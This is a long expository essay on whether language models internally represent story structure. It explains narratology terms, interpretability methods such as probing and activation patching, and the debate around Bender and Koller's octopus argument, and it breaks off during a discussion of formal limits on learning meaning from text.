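# Do Language Models Represent Narrative Structure, and What Would Count as Evidence?

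## What narrative structure is, and what it means for a model to represent it

Narrative structure is the organisation of a story: its events, their order and causes, its characters, and what those characters know and want. Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on them. They write stories and answer questions about them fluently, but researchers disagree about how they do it. Some think a model processing a story computes an internal account of who is where, who did what and who knows about it. Others think it has no account of the events and relies on cues in the wording that happen to predict the next word well. The dispute draws on narratology (the study of how narratives work), the psychology of reading, the philosophy of mind and experiments on the internal workings of neural networks. Words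 like "story", "event" and "representation" have different meanings in these fields, so they need to be defined first.

### One small story and the terms for its parts

In *NarraBench*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) define narrative minimally as someone telling someone else, in some setting and for some reason, that somebody did something, somewhere, at some time, for some reason. A five-sentence story can meet this definition.

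| Sentence | Where the ball is | Who holds it | Where Tom thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tom and Mary left the ball in the kitchen. | kitchen | nobody | kitchen |
| 2. Tom went to the shop. | kitchen | nobody | kitchen |
| 3. Mary wanted to play outside, so she picked up the ball. | kitchen | Mary | kitchen |
| 4. She carried it to the garden. | garden | Mary | kitchen |
| 5. Tom still believed that the ball was in the kitchen. | garden | Mary | kitchen |

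The three columns on the right track the story-world state, meaning what is true in the story at a given point. Tom's belief is part of that state even though the belief is false from sentence four onwards.

The story, in the strict sense, is the events in the order in which they happened. The telling is the order and manner in which a text presents them. *Fabula Entropy Indexing* (2021) calls the story the fabula and the telling the syuzhet, both Russian terms, and notes that readers see only the telling and must infer the story from it. Here the inference is easy because the two orders match. A writer could tell the same story in a different order, opening with Tom hunting through the kitchen, then going back to his trip to the shop, and reaching the garden last. Even in the plain version, readers must infer that Mary walked out of the kitchen, because no sentence mentions it.

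An event is a change of state. Hühn's entry *Event and Eventfulness*, in the Living Handbook of Narratology, distinguishes changes of any kind from changes that matter. "Mary stepped onto the ship" describes a plain event, which becomes decisive only in context, for instance if she is emigrating. Plain events can be identified fairly objectively, but decisive ones depend on interpretation, so experimenters who label "events" in stories need to state which kind they mean. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, sort events by where the change occurs: inside a character, between characters, or in the outside story world. One event can belong to several classes. Mary changes the story world when she carries the ball. Sentence five contains no event, because Tom's mind has not changed.

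Characters are the agents in a story, who act on intentions. Plot depends on causes that connect events. Kukkonen's handbook entry *Plot* cites the novelist E. M. Forster's example, in which "The king died, and then the queen died" is only a story, and adding "of grief" gives it a plot. In Mary's case, the word "so" supplies the cause. Readers would probably infer one without it, because they tend to assume that earlier events cause later ones.

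Psychologists of reading use the term "situation model" for a reader's running mental account of what a text describes, as distinct from memory of its wording. Someone who has forgotten every sentence above may still know that Tom will look in the wrong place. *A Survey of Machine Narrative Reading Comprehension Assessments* (2022), drawing on 1995 work by Zwaan and colleagues, lists five things by which readers index each event: its time, its place, the characters involved, its causal link to earlier events and its bearing on the protagonist's goals. Readers would index sentence four roughly as follows: after Tom left (time), the garden (place), Mary (character), made possible by picking up the ball (causal link) and in service of playing outside (goal). The question is whether a language model computes anything comparable.

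### How a language model processes the text

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes every token's list using the lists for earlier tokens, so the list at "it" in sentence four can reflect the ball in sentence three. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model still used in experiments, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.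 Software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

Training uses the same prediction task. An algorithm runs the model on real text, compares its probabilities with the token that comes next, and adjusts the model's internal settings to make that token more probable. Many models are then trained further on human ratings of their answers. No one labels the objects or places in the text. After "Mary threw the ball across the", the token "lawn" is more likely than "stove", and a model could predict it better with either an internal representation of where Mary is or a crude association between balls and lawns. Next-token training reinforces both, so good prediction alone cannot settle the dispute.

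Researchers use five main tools to study a model's internals. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as the ball's location, from the model's hidden states, without changing the model. Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the corresponding state from a run on another text, such as one where Mary goes to the attic. Ablation switches off chosen components to find out what the model can no longer do. Steering adds the same list of numbers, called a direction, to the hidden states while the model generates text, to shift what it writes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents each hidden state with a few active units from a very large set. Each unit, or feature, corresponds to a direction that researchers can try to label.

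### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"The model represents where the ball is" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest is that the location is decodable: a probe can predict it from hidden states, on stories that the probe did not meet in training. Write Z for the location and h for the hidden state. The information that h carries about Z is

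I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the location before anyone looks at the hidden state and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected error, measured as cross-entropy, can never fall below H(Z | h). A low error therefore guarantees that the information is there. It guarantees little else, and Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) warns that what one may infer from a successful probe is less obvious than its users tend to assume.

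A stronger claim is that the location can be decoded more accurately than surface cues alone allow. A surface cue is a regularity of wording, style or genre that predicts the right answer without any account of the events. One such cue is the place mentioned last, which matches the ball's location after sentence four but not after sentence five. A probe can also work out the location itself instead of reading it from the model's representations. In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026), a decoder recovered the state of simple artificial stories from a model's hidden states with 98.1% accuracy. It reached 98.5% when given only the input embeddings of the current sentence, to which the model had not yet added any context. The decoder could combine the cues across sentences without using the model's own processing.

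The phrase "beyond surface cues" needs qualifying. A hidden state is computed from the text, so it cannot contain information about the story that the text lacks; in symbols, I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; X), where X is the full text. But it can make that information easier to extract. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures this by giving a limited classifier a baseline description of the text, then the baseline together with the hidden state, and taking the gain in performance. The result depends on the baseline. Almost any hidden state looks informative against a weak one, and Jung and colleagues limit their own comparison to the text-only predictors they tried.

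A model can carry information without causally using it. Causal use means that the model's output depends on the information. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates the difference with a map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets even if its owner only uses it to mop up milk. Similarly, a hidden state might carry the ball's location without any later layer using it. Because probes only read the hidden state, testing for causal use requires methods such as patching, ablation and steering, which change the state so that the experimenter can observe the effect on the output.

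The most demanding claim is that the parts of the model's internal account relate to one another as the parts of the story do. Philosophers call this a structural correspondence. It maps each element a of the story to an internal state f(a), so that whenever a stands in a given relation to b in the story, f(a) stands in some matching relation to f(b) inside the model. For example, if Mary is holding the ball, the ball goes where she goes. If a model preserves that relation and uses it, an experimenter who changes the model's internal record of Mary's location from the garden to the attic should find that its record of the ball's location changes too.

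Williams warns that structural correspondences are easy to find, because with enough freedom in choosing the assignment, one can match almost any structure to almost any other. A match may also come from patterns in language. Hidden states for similar colours resemble each other, for example, but people use the words for similar colours in similar sentences, so a model may be tracking only the sentences. Likewise, kitchens, cups and tables appear together in prose much as they do in houses. Williams therefore asks whether the relations among hidden states affect later processing, and whether success at a task depends on how good the match is. One of his examples comes from Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who extracted a single vector from a model answering "Warsaw" to a question about Poland. When they added this vector at the right layer during another prompt, it pushed the model from "China"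 towards "Beijing". This is the right type of evidence, but it is suggestive at best, because the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

A model can use an internal state that lacks the relevant structure. For example, a lone internal marker for "garden" could drive the model's answers without any link to Mary. Structure can also exist without being used. In an example Williams takes from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, neurons in a brain might happen to differ in colour in a pattern that mirrors something outside, even though no process in the brain responds to their colour.

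### When an internal state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any hidden state a representation, but philosophers of cognitive science ask for more. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns their requirements into three testable criteria: the state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the property.

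A successful probe meets the information criterion. To test for use, Harding describes an intervention that reduces the information about one property in a hidden state and leaves the information about all other properties unchanged. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural changes the split to 50–50, that is evidence of use. If the model switches to "was" at 99% and "were" at 1%, the intervention has disrupted something else. In the ball example, the model should start dividing its probability between kitchen and garden; losing Mary's name would suggest that the intervention had also affected other information. No experiment can check every other property, and Harding treats the test as an ideal that real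 experiments approach more or less closely.

The requirement that a state can be wrong is meant to settle what the state is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces this difficulty to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. Suppose the ball is still in the garden after sentence five, but some hidden state has changed from "garden" after sentence four to "kitchen" after sentence five. If the state stands for the ball's location, it is wrong after sentence five. If it stands for the place mentioned last, it is right both times. A theory that doesn't allow for error gives us no way to choose between these readings, because we can always redescribe the state so that it comes out correct. Harding's test is to push the state towards the true value, "garden", while holding other properties fixed. If the model had been answering "kitchen" when asked where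 the ball is, and now answers "garden", the state was misrepresenting the location.

If a model's internal state represents Tom as believing the ball is in the kitchen, the model is correct, even though Tom is mistaken. The model would be wrong if its state represented him as believing the ball is in the garden.

Yetman accepts criteria much like the information and use criteria but rejects the one about error. If a map of Toronto is accurate only about the highways, a driver who stays on them will do as well with it as with a perfect map, so inaccuracy does not by itself explain failure. This is a fair objection to including error in the definition, but mistakes are still useful in practice because they are often the only cases in which the ball's location and a surface cue predict different answers.

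### A story in general, and the plot of this one

A model could pass all of these tests for whether a text is a story, a property that has nothing to do with Mary or her ball. According to the handbook entry *Narrativity* (2013), the narratologist David Herman distinguishes between whether a text is a story, which is a yes-or-no matter, and how storylike it is, which is a matter of degree that he calls narrativity. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) score narrativity from 1 to 5 by averaging ratings of how prominent the agents are, how clearly the events follow one another, and how vivid the world is. They then look for model components whose activity rises with the score. Some of the sparse autoencoder features they find have promising labels, such as "sentences containing significant chronological or sequential events". Another, in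 Google's Gemma-2-2B, is labelled "punctuation and sentence endings". Neither label has anything to do with where the ball is. The punctuation feature's activity correlates with narrativity at 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together, perhaps because stories are punctuated differently from encyclopaedia entries.

Piper and Bagga (2024) make the same distinction in *Using Large Language Models for Understanding Narrative Discourse*. They annotate whether a passage has characters, a setting or a sequence of actions, but not which ones.

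Two edits can distinguish an internal state that represents the plot from one that registers only how storylike the text is. The first changes "garden" to "attic" in sentence four, which changes the plot but leaves the text just as storylike. The second rewrites the whole text as an entry in a household log: "Ball moved, kitchen to garden, by Mary. Tom not informed." Hardly anyone would call that a story, but the ball still moves from the kitchen to the garden, and Tom is still wrong about where it is. A state that represents the plot should change under the first edit and stay the same under the second. The reverse should hold for a state that registers only how storylike the text is.

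## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning, and the replies

Looking for a plot in a model's hidden states makes sense only if text could have taught the model something about events. Bender and Koller (2020) make a well-known argument that seems to rule this out. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), they hold that a system trained only on text has "a priori no way to learn meaning". Much of the dispute since then is about what "meaning" covers.

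### Bender and Koller's argument

The argument rests on two definitions. Form is anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which Bender and Koller write as a set of pairs:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the purposes for which people speak. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Listeners do this by way of the expression's standing meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next. They combine it with what they know about the situation and the speaker, and then guess the intent.

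Given these definitions, the argument is short:

1. Meaning relates linguistic form to something outside language.
2. Training gives a language model form and nothing else.
3. Form alone carries too little evidence for a learner to work out what lies on the other side of the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning from its training.

More text would not help, because more text is only more form.

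Bender and Koller illustrate the argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph through an undersea cable. An octopus that knows no English but is brilliant at statistics taps the cable, though it never sees the islands. It learns to predict B's replies very accurately, then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It manages small talk well, but then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B got on with it. The octopus has no idea what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends something B often said in reply to similar-looking messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A accepts this only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks for advice, and the octopus cannot help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the same emergency as a prompt, one of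 its suggestions was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store.

Two further thought experiments are more tightly controlled. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without seeing any program's inputs and outputs, and then has to run a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a large collection of photographs not linked to the text, and then has to answer questions about a picture. Bender and Koller agree that both tests are absurdly unfair, and their point is that the training data leaves out what the tests require.

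### What the argument predicts

The argument has fewer implications for behaviour than the octopus story suggests. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, accepts it under some common definitions of meaning, but points out that it gives no basis for predictions about tasks carried out wholly in text. If a translation program built a rich internal model of the world from text alone and used it to interpret every sentence, Bender and Koller's definition would still imply that the program translates without meaning. The same would be true of a program that kept perfect track of Mary's ball.

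Bender and Koller also make predictions about behaviour, but these assume that the octopus can memorise but not generalise. They say that people constantly find new things to talk about, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. One of their predictions has already failed. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", got no correct answer in five attempts, and judged the problem to be beyond any pure language model. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models have since learned to add. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to an astronomer, who cannot visit the stars either. Countless theories fit the observations, but a preference for simple ones reduces the number of candidates, and the simplest theory of the messages might be a correct theory of life on the islands.

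This is a good reply to the predictions, but it doesn't address the definition of meaning, because an octopus with a correct theory of the islands has still had no contact with a coconut. The simplest theory of a set of stories also may not be about their events. If the ball is nearly always in the place mentioned last, a rule that picks the last place mentioned is simpler than a record of who carried what where.

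Some researchers still hold the sceptical view, even though its prediction failed. *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025) quotes Bender and Hanna's claim from the same year that models "only manipulate the form of language", without understanding or communicative intent. Lupyan replies that a general-purpose network trained to reduce its prediction errors demonstrably can learn language. Both sides could be right under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, since using language well does not require meaning in that sense.

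### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning depends on a link to objects. "Justice" has no obvious object, and people can reason about the king of San Francisco although there isn't one. Postage stamps do exist, but they could be made of glass, be too small to see or exist only online, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody has considered all these possibilities, so a list of stamps cannot define the concept. Piantadosi and Hill think a stamp's role defines it. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. This view, called conceptual role theory, implies that a model already has part of the concept once it links stamps to letters and delivery in the right way.

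Piantadosi and Hill argue that text can reveal such roles because human concepts produced it, so a learner may be able to work backwards from the text to the concepts. They compare text to a shadow of thought, with fewer dimensions than the original, and cite a result from physics in which researchers reconstructed the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a record of one dimension. Intuition is therefore a poor guide to what text leaves out. Researchers also cannot determine what a model has learned from its training data or objective, and must instead examine how its internal states relate to one another.

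Part of this criticism does not apply to Bender and Koller. They define meaning through intents, which can concern "a purely hypothetical world in the speaker's mind", so the king of San Francisco is not a counterexample. The positive proposal is more interesting, but its main difficulty is that the same pattern of relations can fit many different things.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) raises this difficulty even for the word "and", which looks like the easiest case for conceptual roles. "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but a circuit in an electrical panel can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, and its voltages don't mean anything. The paper then describes an imaginary language, English*, with the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on English* text with the same statistics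 as English text would end up with the same internal settings as a model trained on English, so nothing inside either model could make its words mean what ours do.

The weak point of this thought experiment is that it changes the meanings of words but keeps the text the same. People choose their words according to what they mean. If "kettle" meant glacier, people in a world like ours would use the word in different sentences. Some reinterpretations might leave every pattern in the text unchanged, but not all would.

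There is some evidence that the patterns are quite restrictive. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review work by Schnaus and colleagues, who tried to match the internal geometry of language models to that of image models without using any paired examples. On a small test with ten categories, trying every possible assignment produced up to 100% correct matches. A more scalable method correctly labelled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard ten-category collection, compared with 10% for guessing. This task is close to Bender and Koller's test with the unconnected photographs, and the result suggests that the third premise is too strong, although labelling pictures is much simpler than answering questions about them. Ramidi and Scharp also warn that the shared structure may exist because humans on Earth produced all the data.

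### Reference at second hand

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, ask the narrower question of whether a model's words pick out things in the world. If ants happened to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, they would not be saying anything. But if a student, Luke, texted you the same sentence after reading it in a very short and mistaken article, he would be saying something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, even though his only real belief about Peano is true of Kurt Gödel instead.

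So the name's connection to Peano can't come from Luke's beliefs or experience. Mandelkern and Linzen, following the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, attribute this connection to the name's history in Luke's speech community, which leads back to Peano. The text that trains a language model has that kind of history too. Mandelkern and Linzen also describe Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen for contact. If Izzy learned to send sensible messages, most people would accept that his words referred to things he had never encountered.

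A model may not belong to the community in the relevant way. Speakers may need at least an implicit intention to use a word as others use it, and Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models can have one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say models cannot. They use Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. When that person later uses the name, it refers to the aardvark, so hearing a name is not enough to inherit its reference.

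Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their argument reveals little about what a model has learned. They acknowledge that Bender and Koller's main argument is about learning the relation between words and things, while their own is about whether the words stand in that relation. A photocopy of a novel refers to whatever the novel refers to, even though the photocopier does not understand the plot. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, similarly objects that a chain of past uses does not explain what organisation inside the model lets inherited reference guide its behaviour.

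### Grounding without a body

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that an internal state can be about something in the world if it meets two conditions. First, it must carry information about that thing through some causal route, however indirect. Second, a history of learning or selection must have given it a function that it can fail to perform, which makes misrepresentation possible.

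Text can provide the causal route, because people write it in response to the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only through what others have said, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Even word order can reflect the order of events. The verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" come in the order in which Caesar came, saw and conquered.

The history is harder to find in next-token prediction, which rewards a model for predicting the text even when the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to the later training on human ratings, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters usually judge answers partly on truthfulness, so this training measures the answers against the facts. That gives the model the function of stating facts, which it can fail to perform.

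On this account, grounding requires neither images nor a body, and neither is enough for it. If implants recorded everything millions of people see, hear and do, a model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far richer sensory data than any language model, but it would still be learning from other people's encounters with the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, lacks grounding because nothing in its training sets a standard of truth.

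Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, objects that feedback training mainly controls a model's outputs and hardly changes its internal representations, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a state's function depends on its history, even if the state itself has hardly changed. But if feedback hardly changes the states, the grounding it adds cannot explain how a model follows a story, because the model must have been able to do that before the feedback.

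Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, makes the more sweeping objection that every theory of grounding is one more description in language, while grounding itself, if it exists, is not a linguistic relation. This objection seems too broad, since digestion isn't a linguistic relation either, and physiologists describe it without difficulty.

### Looking at the representations

The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick regards objections based on missing symbols or missing grounding as premature until researchers have characterised the models' representations, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). This is the most useful of the replies for deciding whether models represent narrative structure, but it leaves open which findings would count as evidence, and a sceptic who defines meaning by intentions could dismiss almost any of them.

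In practice, sceptics do make claims about the inside of the model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that words need intentions and beliefs behind them, but allow these to be implicit. They take an implicit belief to consist of internal units that correspond to the things in some system and whose properties vary with the properties of those things. This is close to the structural correspondence defined earlier, and experimenters can look for it. They deny that language models have any such units, partly because "bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment.

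That is true only of the vector that enters the model, before any layer has added context. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and "theatrical play". This means experiments can test one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons, but it doesn't refute their whole case, since a context-sensitive vector may still fall short of an intention. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* attempts such a test, and its experiments indicate that links between words and a described environment can emerge during training.

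### What the argument implies for fiction

A story's meaning has at least three parts, and the argument affects them very differently.

The text of a story, with help from general knowledge, largely fixes the relations inside the story world, such as that the ball is in the garden, that Mary put it there, and that Tom doesn't know. General knowledge, such as the fact that a carried object moves with its carrier, is also reflected in text. When a character carries something to a garden, later sentences tend to have people finding it there. Both the action and its consequence appear in the training data, so a learner does not need to see anything outside language to connect them.

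If someone exchanged the words "garden" and "volcano" in every text ever written, training would produce the same model with two labels swapped. The model would contain even less information than before about what our word "volcano" refers to, but it could track the ball just as well in a story where Mary carries it to the volcano. English* is this swap on a larger scale. It calls into question the link between the story's words and real objects, but leaves intact the pattern of who is where and who knows what.

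Bender and Koller themselves allow that a model could perhaps learn abstract structures, such as graphs of who did what to whom, from form alone, though they refuse to call these meaning. They also exempt training on reading comprehension datasets, which spell out semantic relations between pieces of text. So their argument gives no reason to think that a text-trained model cannot represent a plot, or that one does. They also report an experiment by Niven and Kao on BERT, an early language model from Google that had done surprisingly well at judging arguments. Its performance fell to chance once negated versions of the test items removed the helpful cues in the wording. A model could likewise fail to follow a story because it relies on such cues, whether or not it has had any contact with the things the story describes.

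Sometimes the text does not settle the relations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses. If nothing else in the story shows which one is, a model that represents both possibilities has followed the story as well as anyone could.

Stories also refer to real people and places, such as Napoleon in *War and Peace* or London in a novel set there. The argument applies directly to these references, and inherited reference is probably the best reply. But much of a plot can survive without them. If a writer moved Mary's garden from London to an invented town, the ball would still be in the garden and Tom would still be wrong. Invented characters need no link to the world. The text introduces Mary, and her name refers to whoever did what the text says Mary did.

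The author's intent is a different matter. Suppose the story ended with "Tom, as always, knew exactly where everything was." The standing meaning is praise, but the author intends mockery. Bender and Koller's definition fits this case best, because their account of understanding is about getting from standing meaning to intent. A reader can detect the irony by noticing that the sentence contradicts the story-world state, so an accurate account of the plot helps with some irony. It won't help with a private joke or a political allusion that nothing in the text reveals, but human readers who know only the text would miss those too.

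Text contains a lot of indirect evidence about intent, such as reviews, interviews with authors and arguments about whether somebody was joking. Bender and Koller would call this more form. But they accept that some Java code on GitHub includes tests that pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. Literary criticism might do something similar for fiction. How far it could go is partly a mathematical question. Merrill and colleagues have proved limits on learning meaning from text, and *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) proves that form without context yields impoverished representations of what speakers intend.

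Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who take the sceptical view, hold that when a model writes a story, readers supply its meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. If so, no one intended the irony in the story, however obvious it seems to readers. But the model might still have computed where the ball was before it wrote the sentence about Tom.

### Models that learn from more than text

The second premise is false of many current models. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* notes that the most capable ones no longer train on text alone. They also learn from images, and developers adjust them using human ratings. Bender and Koller never claimed that their argument covered such models. They accept that a system could learn meaning from additional data to the extent that the data reflect communicative intent. Bowman likewise says that their argument supports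 no strong prediction about these models.

This argument cannot show that these models haven't learned meaning, but that doesn't mean they have. The extra data also help more with some parts of a story's meaning than with others. Pictures can help a model connect the word "garden" with gardens, and a rater who marks down a literal answer to a sarcastic question provides evidence about intent that the octopus never had. Neither is obviously necessary for working out that Mary has the ball.

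This makes older and smaller models useful to experimenters. GPT-2 learned from text alone, so if its hidden states track the ball, text was enough to teach it to do so. In a current chatbot, the same finding could be due to the text, the pictures or the raters.

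## Mathematical limits on recovering meaning from text

Bender and Koller's third premise is that form carries too little evidence about meaning, but they don't quantify that evidence in their octopus story. Two groups of researchers have since expressed this premise mathematically. One proved that a learner restricted to a certain type of clue cannot master some very simple languages, however many clues it collects. The other calculated how often anyone who sees only an utterance can tell what the speaker meant. Because of how the two groups define their terms, neither result shows that a model can't follow a plot.

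### A learner with an oracle

*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) starts from the tests that programmers write into their code. A line such as "x = 3; assert x == 3" states that x and 3 have the same value at that point. Programmers want their tests to pass, so these statements are usually true, and a learner could use them as evidence of what code means. Ordinary prose has rough equivalents, such as "This cat is the cat that Mary owns".

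A real collection of text contains only the assertions that people happened to write. Merrill and colleagues give their learner something far better, an oracle that it can consult about any two expressions e and e′ in any context κ. The context is the text to the left and right of the expression. If ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in that context, the oracle is the function

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

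To succeed, the learner needs two programs. The first, an emulator, queries the oracle and turns each expression into a stored representation. The second, a comparer, has no access to the oracle. It takes two of these representations and a context, and must always determine correctly whether the expressions have the same value in that context. The same two programs must work for every language in a given class, because the learner does not know in advance which language it will face.

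This standard is easier to meet than Bender and Koller's because it ignores what the expressions refer to. It only requires the expressions' representations to match when their values match.

### Why emulation works when values never change

A language is strongly transparent if every expression has the same value in every context where it is valid. In a language of sums, "2+6" is 8 wherever it appears. Formally, for every expression e and context κ, either the value of e in κ, written ⟦e | κ⟧, equals its value on its own, or e is not valid in κ.

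For these languages the emulator can be very simple. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and queries the oracle on whether each one has the same value as the target expression when both stand alone. It stops at the first "yes" and stores that string's position in the list. For both "2+6" and "5+3", it stops at "8". The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the target expression itself.

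Two expressions therefore get the same stored number exactly when they have the same value on their own. Under strong transparency, the same holds in every other context, so the comparer only has to check whether the numbers match.

The procedure is too slow to be practical, but the proof is about what is possible in principle. The learner groups "2+6", "5+3" and "8" together without finding out what eight is. Merrill and colleagues extend the method to other relations, such as one sentence entailing another, by storing a table of the oracle's answers instead of a single position.

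### A number that nobody writes down

Strong transparency fails as soon as a name can stand for different things. In code, x may be 2 in one program and 9 in the next, and in fiction "she" is Mary in one story and someone else in another. Merrill and colleagues built a small Python language in which this defeats the learner. Here is one of its programs:

```
def leq():
    return 7 < M
print(leq())
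```

The 7 could be any whole number n, which the learner can see. M is a constant whose value, m, may be any whole number or infinity. This value is fixed for the whole language but never appears in any program. For every n, the learner has to determine whether "leq()" has the same value as "True", which it does when n is less than m.

Suppose that m is infinite. The learner queries the oracle about programs with n = 10, 100 and 1,000, and the oracle returns a match each time. Eventually the learner has to stop querying and store its representations. If m had been 1,001, the oracle would have returned the same answers, and the learner would have stored the same representations. For a program with n = 5,000, however, "leq()" is true if m is infinite and false if m is 1,001. The comparer has identical inputs in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. Querying larger numbers doesn't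 help, since m could always be one more than the largest number tried.

The proof is correct, but it depends on demanding conditions. If n has a maximum, the learner can find m by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 questions for values up to a million. The proof also treats a single mistake as failure, even though a learner that assumed m was enormous might be wrong only on programs that nobody would ever write. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they prove nothing about natural languages, although they expect a similar result to hold there.

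Their theorem gives limited support to that expectation. Natural language is not strongly transparent, but *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), which also tests the theory on trained models, points out that a weaker condition might be enough for emulation. The learner fails on the Python language because of a fact that the text never states and that has infinitely many possible values, not because of context-dependence alone.

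A story could have the same feature. A wizard might make a magic door that opens only for visitors below a certain age, and keep that age secret. Visitors aged 10, 100 and 1,000 all get through. However many such visitors the story describes, neither a person nor a language model can tell from it whether there is an age limit. The story of Mary's ball is different because it includes the sentence that settles what "it" means there, even though "it" means something different in other stories.

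### Clues in what people choose to say

The oracle reveals only whether two expressions match. Text also contains evidence of another sort, because people have reasons for saying one thing and leaving out another. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, proved that this evidence can be enough to recover entailment. They assume speakers who try to be informative and brief. Such a speaker who has just said "I have two cats" has no reason to add "I have a cat". Under this assumption, sentence x entails sentence y exactly when

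p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where p is the probability of a text and $ marks its end. Roughly, adding y after x is as pointless as saying y twice. A model that predicted these speakers' text perfectly would therefore contain the information needed to decide what entails what, though nobody had ever labelled an entailment for it.

Counting sentences alone would require an impractical amount of text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that the test needs about 10¹⁰ sentences when x and y have four words each, and about 10¹⁷ when they have ten. The larger figure is around ten million times the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A model that generalises across similar sentences might need much less.

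Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test with probabilities from real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance on standard datasets, but the models gave entailed sentences higher scores, while the theory predicts lower ones. This is probably because people repeat themselves. Speakers who avoided redundancy would produce an entailed sentence at most about once in 100,000 sentences, but the researchers found that the preceding five sentences entailed 0.24% of sentences on Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles.

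The theory is wrong about how people write, but the models' probabilities still reflect something about which statements follow from which. This weakens the case for extending Merrill and colleagues' impossibility proof to language in general, because the proof covers only what a learner can get from assertions.

### How often a decoder can be right

*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, by Emily Cheng and Ryan Cotterell, replaces the all-or-nothing standard with a probability. It also concerns what a speaker intends, which can go well beyond what the words mean, as when a builder shouts "Slab!" to get someone to bring him one.

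Let M be the intended meaning, U the utterance, and C the context, which includes the setting, the people present and anything they have already said. The uncertainty that the utterance leaves about the meaning has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U).

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows both the utterance and the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume that it is usually small, since people generally understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the information about the meaning that the context supplies and the utterance does not. It is large at the building site, because someone who found "Slab!" written on a slip of paper could not tell whether it was an order, a warning or an answer to a question.

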